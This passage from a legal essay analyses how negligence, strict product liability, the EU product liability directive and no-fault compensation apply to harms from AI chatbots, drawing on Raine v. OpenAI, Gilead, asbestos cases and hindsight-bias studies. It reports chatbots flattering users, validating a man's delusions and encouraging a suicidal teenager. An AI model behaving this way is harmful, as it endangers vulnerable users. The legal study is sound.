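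The withdrawal is hard to fault. The company began correcting the model that same night, and took a day to reverse the release fully only to avoid causing new problems. Someone hurt on the Saturday would therefore have a stronger claim about the launch than about the speed of the response.

### Watching, warning and correcting

Many American states require a seller to warn customers when it learns, after a product is on sale, of a danger it could not have known about before. Under the Restatement on product liability, the seller should warn them if a reasonable person would. That depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether they already know of it, whether a warning would reach them in time to be useful, and whether the danger justifies the expense. The Restatement normally requires a recall only if a regulator orders one, though a seller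 that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with care.

These rules suit a lawnmower that its maker sold ten years ago and cannot trace, but they fit a hosted chatbot badly. The chatbot's developer provides the service anew in each conversation, usually has a way to contact account holders, and can replace the model overnight. Most of the reasons for limiting recalls therefore don't apply, and it makes more sense to ask whether it was reasonable to keep the model in service that day. A developer that has published a model's weights is closer to the lawnmower maker, because it can publish a warning and a corrected version but cannot make anyone heed the warning or switch versions.

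Courts can treat a developer as knowing what reasonable monitoring would have revealed. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a duty to correct by ignoring complaints.

The same issue arises with a single dangerous user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs. If the case goes further, whether OpenAI responded reasonably may depend on when it knew, or should have known, about the danger.

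### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

OpenAI trains its models to respond to suicidal users, so it could hardly say that it never expected such people to use its chatbot. The negligence claim is largely about whether its safeguards were good enough. The parents allege that the company already had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material, and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. In Hand's terms, they are arguing that the precaution would have imposed almost no burden. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about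 a week, and that its automated systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but no one intervened.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. The directions to seek help are evidence of care. The earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant mainly to causation, and the breach of the terms is relevant to Adam's share of the blame.

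The comparison with copyright probably understates the harm of blocking, because ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager may leave him alone when he is most at risk, while refusing to reproduce song lyrics harms nobody. But the company could instead have refused to give any practical detail, brought in a human reviewer or alerted a parent, and a jury would have to consider those options too.

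On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If staff knew this before April 2025, leaving the weakness in place would be hard to defend. Otherwise, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations, given that some users had them every day.

A judge has since grouped *Raine* with similar suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still pursuing such claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026. No jury verdict in *Raine* had been reported by then.

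### The Los Angeles social media verdict

The nearest jury decision concerns social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn of the dangers to minors (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Asks Court to Toss Verdict in Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). The plaintiff, a twenty-year-old woman named Kaley, said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google the rest.

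Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Attacking the design was safer than attacking the content, because a federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, holding that Section 230 did not bar the claims (Mealey's, *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July, and no decision had been reported by early December.

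That verdict is still the only one in the Los Angeles cases. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that the next two teenagers chosen for trial had settled or dropped their claims. A second trial ended during jury selection, when Snap became the last defendant to settle (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

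Plaintiffs suing AI developers can use the same strategy by attacking the decision to train a model on users' approval, or to give it a loving personality, without arguing over each sentence it wrote. The verdict shows that jurors may accept such an argument even when the company insists, as Meta did, that a teenager's mental health is too complex to blame on one app. It does not show which design choices they would consider careless, because juries do not publish reasons. *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes one juror as saying that they had wanted the companies "to feel it", which explains the punishment better than the finding of negligence.

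### Negligence without a defect

Kaley and the Raines both complained about the product the company had supplied. A plaintiff might instead complain that a company took too long to replace an acceptable product with a better one. The California Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* in August 2026.

Gilead Sciences began selling an HIV drug called TDF in 2001 and was also developing a related drug, TAF. In a two-week trial, 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and obtained approval to sell it in 2015. People who said TDF had injured them sued, alleging that TAF worked as well and was less likely to damage the kidneys and bones, and that Gilead had held it back to make the most of its patents. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer. The plaintiffs conceded that TDF was not defective.

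The court held that Gilead owed the plaintiffs no duty of care in deciding whether and when to bring TAF to market. Foreseeability depends on what a company could have known when it decided, and the judges thought that no drug maker could reliably know from such early trials that one drug was safer than another. They also feared that jurors would second-guess difficult decisions about research spending, and that drug makers would then develop fewer drugs. The judges had "substantial doubt" that a drug maker could ever be negligent over a product with no defect, but left that question open. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that a jury should decide what Gilead knew. Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules* reported that the six-to-one decision disposed of thousands of claims.

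An AI developer that kept an old model running while a safer one was still in testing will cite *Gilead*, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the court relied heavily on TAF needing both years of further trials and a federal agency's approval. A developer can often switch models in a day without asking anyone. The decision also doesn't prevent a claim that the model already in use was unsafe, which is what the Raines allege.

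Developers may face an awkward choice over *Gilead*. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. If a developer persuades a court that its chatbot is a service, it avoids strict product liability but finds it harder to argue that, like a manufacturer, it is responsible only for defects.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

This evidence is expensive to collect. The plaintiff needs the developer's test results and internal messages, and experts who can explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs should not always have to collect it. In Ramakrishnan's example, a chatbot agrees with a plainly psychotic man that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he then kills her. Her family could probably find evidence of carelessness, but the cost of looking for it lowers the settlement they can expect and may deter them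 from suing.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence. It would apply when a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect. Proof of that behaviour would be enough to send the question of breach to a jury, which could find the developer careless without expert testimony. The plaintiff would still have to prove her injury and its cause. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

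Courts can already infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the judges held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". American product liability law has a similar malfunction doctrine, which lets jurors infer a defect from the way a product failed.

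One objection is that frontier models are not like barrels, because even a carefully built model sometimes behaves terribly. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a careful developer's model encourages a suicidal user once in ten million conversations and a careless developer's does so once in a million. After a billion conversations, the careful developer has about 100 such cases and the careless one about 1,000. A single transcript does little to show whether the developer was careless, since both would have many like it. The rate is far more informative, and so is a failure that went on for weeks with one user.

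The milder version of the doctrine can handle this, because the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to, and the developer has the records that would show how rare the failure was and how thoroughly it had tested for it. A developer that never measured the failure rate would have no such evidence, which is reasonable, since it would otherwise benefit from not having looked. The stronger version is riskier because a careful developer would lose if the records were inconclusive, and liability would begin to resemble strict liability.

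It may also be hard to say what counts as a malfunction. Encouraging a child to kill himself clearly does, but a slightly wrong drug dose in an otherwise sensible answer may be an ordinary error. A model's behaviour would also be weaker evidence against the developer if a user had spent hours tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI says that Adam Raine got round its safeguards. A court would have to decide whether such manipulation takes a case outside the doctrine or is something for the developer to prove to the jury.

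## Can a developer be liable for a danger nobody could have known?

Negligence law excuses a developer that took reasonable care, even if its model injured someone. Strict liability removes that excuse because it depends on the product or activity that caused the injury, not on how carefully anyone behaved. Under strict liability, a cleaner who was injured after a chatbot told her two products were safe to mix would not have to find out what the developer's staff knew or which tests a sensible company would have run.

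Even under strict liability, a developer is usually not liable for a danger nobody could have discovered, because judges and legislators have reintroduced foreseeability into most forms of it. They have done so at different points in the legal test, and sometimes the developer has to prove that the danger was unknowable.

### Dangerous activities

English law has a strict rule for people who keep dangerous things on their land. It comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords had to decide whether the rule covered harm that nobody could have expected. Workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent on the floor for years. The solvent sank into the chalk and reached a borehole more than a mile away that supplied drinking water. At most, someone at the tannery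 could have foreseen that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody. The tannery won because the judges held that the type of damage had to be foreseeable, even though taking care was no defence under the rule.

The water company also pointed out that the solvent was still polluting the water now that everyone knew about it. Lord Goff answered that the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control by then, so the tannery should face no stricter liability than negligence would impose. A developer that had published a model's weights could argue the same about a danger discovered later, although, unlike the tannery, it would have given up control on purpose.

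The American rule, in section 20 of the Restatement's volume on physical harm, covers "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage. A demolition firm therefore pays for a window its blast breaks, even if it set the charge carefully. The rule does not cover an activity that nobody had reason to think dangerous.

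Common usage is a further obstacle for people suing AI developers. The Restatement's commentary treats transmitting electricity as common, even though few companies do it, because the electricity reaches nearly every home. The same reasoning could apply to frontier models, which few companies build. Ramakrishnan expects the argument for strict liability to weaken as more developers build powerful models, and notes that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to their users.

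Some scholars, including Gabriel Weil, would still apply a version of this rule to the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid unaided is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complicated code, and both are more dangerous than one that finds flaws only in simple code. Drawing a line between them means deciding how much risk is too much, given the reasons for a release, and courts already do that in negligence cases. A legislature could probably avoid this difficulty by listing a few capabilities, much as it lists explosives, but it could list only dangers that somebody had already thought of.

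### Defects in American product law

Section 2 of the Restatement on product liability (1998) describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm" and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The test for warnings is similar and also refers to foreseeable risks, so only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict.

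A manufacturing defect claim is unlikely to help the cleaner. Ramakrishnan thinks a chatbot's bad behaviour is probably not a manufacturing defect, since every copy of the model has the flaw. The cleaner could reply that the developer intended to build an accurate model and failed, but by that reasoning almost any bad design would be a manufacturing defect. She would do better to propose an alternative design, perhaps one that checked questions about household chemicals against a reliable database. She would then be arguing about foreseeable risks and reasonable precautions, much as in a negligence case.

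California gives plaintiffs another way to prove a design defect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe in a foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The first test, consumer expectations, does not depend on what the maker could have known about the risk, and Ramakrishnan calls it arguably the only genuinely strict form of liability for design. The cleaner could say that ordinary people do not expect a chatbot to tell them to make poison gas. But California courts limit the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and the developer would argue that chatbots are too new and complicated for that.

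### The asbestos and antibiotic cases

Courts in New Jersey and California have ruled directly on whether a maker must pay for failing to warn of a danger nobody could have known about.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers said that asbestos insulation had ruined their lungs, some of them after exposure in the 1930s. The makers said that until the 1960s American doctors believed asbestos endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed much more of the dust. A judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey Supreme Court left that dispute for trial. It assumed that the makers were right and ruled unanimously that their ignorance would still be no defence to strict liability, because the insulation was unsafe without a warning whether or not they were to blame.

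The court thought that the price of a product should include the cost of the injuries it causes. The makers objected that nobody can price a danger nobody has thought of, so the cost would end up in everybody's insurance premiums. The judges saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost that way to leaving it with the people who got sick. They also expected that trials about what scientists could have discovered in a given year would be slow, expensive and confusing for jurors.

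One argument for liability is that an industry helps determine what science knows about its products, because it decides how much to spend on safety research, and makers should not benefit from having done too little. This applies even more to frontier AI than to asbestos. Any university could study asbestos, but only a few companies have full access to the most capable models and the computing power to study them. Whether anyone could have known about a model's danger therefore depends partly on how much its developer spent on research.

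Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). A doctor had given his daughter an antibiotic called Declomycin from infancy until the end of 1963, when she was three, and her teeth had come in grey. The court held that a maker has to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about, since a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". It limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. The court said little about what made asbestos different, beyond stressing that drugs are vital to health.

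Under *Feldman*, plaintiffs were still better off than in negligence, because the maker had to prove that the information was not reasonably available. The court also expected a maker to keep up with its field as an expert would, and said that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers could be enough to require a warning, even without a scientific study. By that standard, a chatbot developer with thousands of complaints about deluded relatives could not wait for psychiatrists to publish studies before warning users. The most damaging evidence against Lederle was its own letters. In November 1962 it had proposed a warning about discoloured teeth for all its drugs of this type, yet it sold Declomycin without one until December 1963, partly because the federal regulator wanted more evidence. The court ordered a new trial.

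The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked around asbestos at a naval shipyard for 35 years. The court held that the makers could present evidence that nobody could have known of the risk, because excluding it would make them "the virtual insurer" of their products' safe use. In an earlier case about drugs, the court had worried that companies would develop fewer new products if later discoveries could increase their liability. Most states that had considered the question also required that the danger be knowable.

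The California rule is still stricter than negligence. A maker may know of a small risk and reasonably decide not to mention it, but under *Anderson* it can be liable anyway, because users are entitled to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Justice Broussard of the California Supreme Court added that the decision was narrow and concerned missing warnings. It does not settle how courts should treat design claims under the consumer-expectations test.

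### Is a chatbot a product?

These rules on defects apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. The Restatement defines a product as a tangible object sold commercially, but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, partly because the score was information rather than an object.

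A chatbot gives information, as the encyclopedia did, but it also has designed features, which some trial judges now consider separately. In the federal litigation over social media, a California judge in 2023 asked whether each of the platforms' functions resembled something in a physical product. The *Garcia* order likewise let product claims proceed as far as they concerned the design of Character.AI's app. Claims about how teenagers become attached to a chatbot therefore have a better chance than claims about a false statement. The cleaner's complaint may be harder to win because it closely resembles the mushroom eaters' claim.

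Two proposals in Congress would change this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or selling an unreasonably dangerous system. It would also restrict contract terms that waive the developer's liability. Classifying AI systems as products would remove the obstacle that the mushroom case poses to the cleaner's claim. But the bill's design test, like the Restatement's, depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, so it would do little for someone injured by an unknowable danger.

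The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Congress enacted that without exceptions, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had not expected the action. Courts would have to decide which actions are the model's own. An AI agent that deletes a stranger's files has clearly acted against a third party. The cyclist would have a harder case, because the chatbot only agreed with the driver who hit her. The cleaner might not be covered at all, because she was a user.

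### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of EU laws, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The directive also covers free products if a business supplies them. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data.

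The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December" because the original wording left products first sold on the 9th under neither the old directive nor the new one. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. This will cause arguments about when an updated model becomes a new product, because chatbots that went on sale before that date have changed every few weeks since.

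Member states must also have national legislation implementing the directive in force by the same day. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is relevant but not decisive, because people may be entitled to more safety than the company promises. The company also cannot exclude its liability by contract. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a court would probably reach the same result as in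 *Gilead* if a developer were slow to replace an acceptable model.

If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, including by being able to supply software updates, courts consider when that control ended, not just the release date. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They cannot do so if the defect came from software under their control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer whose chatbot became dangerous after an update in March could not defend itself by proving that the January version was safe.

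A developer that has published its weights may also have control in this sense, because it can still offer a corrected version. The directive exempts free and open-source software, but only if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify.

The development-risk defence makes foreseeability relevant again. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the product went on sale or the period when the manufacturer controlled it.

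The defence is ambiguous because it refers to scientific knowledge at launch "or" while the product is under the developer's control. A developer might argue that it needs to prove only that the defect was undiscoverable at launch. That reading would make the words about control almost pointless, and one of the recitals refers only to knowledge during the period of control. On the better reading, the developer of a hosted chatbot loses the defence once scientific knowledge makes the flaw discoverable, and is liable for injuries after that unless it fixes the flaw or withdraws the model.

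Countries can also remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines. Countries may keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Any new rule removing the defence must be limited to specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The country must also normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try to remove the defence for a category such as AI companions for children, but not for all products.

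### Unknown risks and undetectable flaws

The Court of Justice explained the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The British version referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission complained that this would excuse a company that was no worse than its competitors. The court held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whatever the industry's practice. It dismissed the complaint because British judges could still interpret the words that way.

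The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, thought a manufacturer should know about work that an American researcher publishes in English in an international journal, but not necessarily about work that an academic in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local one. That excuse would be weaker today for a company whose chatbot reads Chinese. A discovery that a competitor has kept secret is a better modern example of inaccessible knowledge.

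The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned a risk that was known but impossible to detect in a particular item. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis they could not identify, but for part of the period covered by the case they could not detect it in a given bag. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence protects producers only from unknown risks, so a supplier that knows some of its bags are infected, but not which, cannot use it. An Amsterdam court had decided the opposite in 1999, in a case about blood infected with HIV. In deciding that the blood was defective, Burton refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections, and later English judges have criticised him for that. His interpretation of the defence is more persuasive,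 because otherwise the losses from a supplier's decision to keep selling despite a known danger would fall on the people it harmed.

Every developer knows that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but cannot predict which answers will be false. This resembles the blood case, and on Burton's reasoning the developer could not use the defence against the cleaner. The developer's position is in one way worse than the blood service's, because the service could not test each bag, while the developer can test the model that all the chatbot's users share as often as it likes.

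Unlike in the blood cases, a claimant could argue that every flaw in a language model is discoverable, because anyone can elicit a harmful answer by typing the right words. The developer would reply that a one-in-a-million failure might take three million testers to find. But the defence depends on whether science could discover the defect, so the expense of searching is a poor answer on its own. If courts accept the claimant's argument, the defence will hardly ever protect a chatbot developer.

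The description of the defect also matters, as it does in negligence. If it were as broad as "models sometimes behave badly", no failure of a language model could ever be unknown. It seems fairer to ask whether anyone knew of a tendency specific enough to look for. Sycophancy was such a tendency well before April 2025. But if a model gave dangerous medical advice only to people who write in a certain rural dialect, because of an effect of its training that no researcher had imagined, the developer should have the defence at first. It should lose the defence for injuries that happen after somebody publishes a method for detecting such effects.

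### Who should bear the loss?

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave the best-known moral argument for liability without fault in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He argued that because people take credit for the good results of their choices, even when they were lucky, they should also accept responsibility for the bad ones. He compared acting to placing a bet, and thought it fair to hold people responsible for the outcomes as long as they win more often than they lose. But he thought the law needed a further reason to make someone pay compensation, such as that the activity was especially dangerous.

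The comparison to betting fits a frontier developer well. The developer knowingly releases a product whose behaviour it cannot predict and collects the revenue if all goes well, whereas the cyclist placed no bet. Judges have used a more commercial version of this argument. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack, the court said in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes that if a machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its use harms the public and ought to stop.

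Ramakrishnan's objection is that a developer's earnings are a poor measure of what its model is worth, because most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose that a chatbot's answers about doses of medicine earn the developer $20 million a year, give users another $200 million of benefit and cause $50 million of injuries. (The figures are invented.) The public as a whole gains

$20 million + $200 million − $50 million = $170 million.

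If the developer had to pay for every injury, it would lose $30 million a year and stop answering. Under negligence, it would pay only for injuries it should have prevented. Ramakrishnan also describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into databases. Hardly any court would make the developer pay for the beginner's thefts just because its model had taught him to program.

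Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer could take a general subsidy and still refuse to answer the question about doses. Only a subsidy tied to particular kinds of answer would work, and it would be extremely hard to run. Ramakrishnan seems right about this, but the argument is a weaker answer to the complaint of unfairness, because it gives no reason why the cleaner should bear the cost of everybody else's good advice.

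The objection is also weaker for dangers that nobody could have known about. A developer can have its model refuse questions about doses because it knows the risk, but it cannot do the same for a danger nobody has imagined. Liability for such dangers would therefore work more like a general tax on releasing models. It might still discourage some releases, as the judges in California feared, but it would not make developers withhold one kind of answer after another.

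### Compensation without a defendant at fault

Another way to compensate people for unforeseeable injuries is to pay them without deciding who was at fault. Congress did this for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. People who believe a vaccine injured them file a claim against the federal government, and officials called special masters decide it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which they must appear. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to show another cause. Other claimants must prove causation, but no claimant has to prove carelessness or a defect.

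The awards include up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and are funded by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In return, manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that nobody can sue them over a vaccine's design. In a 2015 study that Ramakrishnan cites, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom credits the scheme with reviving the vaccine market, but she also found that claims were often slow and bitterly contested.

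A compensation scheme would be harder to design for AI than for vaccines. A vaccination is a single recorded event with a short list of known side effects, so a scheme can presume that the vaccine caused them. Chatbots have no such list, and one would not include an injury nobody could foresee, so the claimant would have to prove causation. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states use compensation schemes when no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

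Tran considers vaccine injury compensation schemes as a model for AI but doubts that taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly serve the public as vaccination does. Ramakrishnan wonders why a government that pays regardless of fault should cover only injuries caused by AI. A scheme with that limit would compensate a cyclist hit by a man whom a chatbot had deluded, but might not compensate one hit by a man whose delusion had nothing to do with AI.

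A levy on developers would answer Tran's objection about public money. It would also suit unknown dangers better than ordinary insurance, because an insurer must set premiums in advance, while a fund can raise the levy after claims start to arrive. But if every developer paid the same rate, careful developers would subsidize careless ones.

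## Does knowing the outcome distort the judgement?

Most claims against a developer depend partly on what it could have known before the injury. The people who decide those claims know that the injury happened and may find it hard to set that knowledge aside.

Suppose a developer's tests put the chance of a serious failure at 2 per cent, and the model then fails. One juror now feels the chance must have looked more like 20 per cent. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable after learning it happened. Another juror accepts the 2 per cent figure but thinks worse of the launch than she would have if it had gone well, which is outcome bias. A third juror thinks the failure suggests the tests were poor, and he may be right. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision, and proposes a framework for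 deciding how much weight it deserves and whether jurors should hear it.

### The first experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave several hundred Israeli students short accounts of real but obscure events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975, reprinted 2003). Some students read no outcome, while others read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. All of them then estimated how likely each of the four had been. One group that read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while similar students who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

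Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats. Jurors could easily read a developer's internal messages the same way. For example, the OpenAI testers' vague unease before the April 2025 update stands out far more to a reader who knows what followed.

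Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a successful 2021 replication by Chen and colleagues, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites later studies that found the bias in many laboratory and real-world settings. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary considerably.

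### The drawbridge experiment

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested hindsight bias in a negligence decision, using 76 Stanford students. One group heard a city committee discuss whether to employ someone to watch a new drawbridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. This would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the students were to approve the precaution only if they put the yearly chance of a preventable flood above 10 per cent. Six of the 25 students in this group (24 per cent) approved it.

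The other 51 students heard nearly the same evidence at a mock trial. The city had not employed anyone, and in the bridge's first winter a loose barge and ice had lodged under it, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The judge told the students to apply the same 10 per cent threshold, using only what the city could have known when it decided. Twenty-nine of them (57 per cent) held the city liable.

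With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percentage points. Each student also decided alone, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. Both may have exaggerated the effect. Kamin and Rachlinski add that the committee group may have been the one that was wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened.

### How much one accident should teach

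Some of the difference could also be legitimate learning. Suppose that, before the first winter, an engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the yearly flood risk is 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 14 per cent. (These figures are invented.) Her best estimate of the risk is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%.

The river then floods in the first winter. Because a flood is more likely if the higher figure is correct, Bayes' rule raises the probability of that figure from 40 per cent to

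(0.4 × 0.14) / (0.4 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 70%.

Her new best estimate is

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 14% = 11%.

She was right to reject the precaution before the flood, even though she would be right to adopt it for the next winter. A juror who used the 11 per cent estimate to condemn the original decision would be relying on information the city did not have. Similarly, an injury may be a good reason to withdraw a chatbot but not to condemn its launch.

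A single accident should change a risk estimate less when that estimate was already well supported. It should also change the estimate very little for a chatbot with 500 million users, because at least one injury was almost certain even at a very low rate. The number of injuries would be much more informative.

Judges often find this sort of reasoning difficult. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, describe giving federal magistrate judges a problem based on *Byrne v Boadle*, the case of the falling barrel. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90 per cent chance of falling, and a safely secured one has a 1 per cent chance. If a barrel falls, the chance that carelessness was to blame is

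(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%.

About 40 per cent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 per cent, but about as many chose 76 to 100 per cent. Fewer than 20 per cent of doctors answered a similar medical problem correctly.

### When judges resist the bias

Guthrie and colleagues also tested judges for hindsight bias. In their study, 165 judges read about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for bringing claims he knew to be hopeless. Some judges learned that an appeal court had upheld the penalty, some that it had struck the penalty down, and some that it had ordered a milder one. All the judges then said which result had been most likely. Across the three groups, the shares of judges who chose the result they had learned added up to 172 per cent, when they would have added up to 100 per cent if knowing the result had made no difference.

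The judges were much better at setting aside the outcome when they ruled on a police search. An officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Of the judges who were asked beforehand to allow a search of the boot, 24 per cent found enough evidence to justify one. Other judges learned that the officer had searched without permission and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder. Of these, 28 per cent held the search lawful, but the difference was not statistically significant.

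Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, found the same pattern in three experiments with 900 judges. Knowing what a search had turned up affected the judges' estimates of its likely result but not their rulings. They suspect that the many detailed rules about searches lead judges to reason through the law rather than rely on intuition.

Negligence law has fewer rules of that kind. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case. The judges who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

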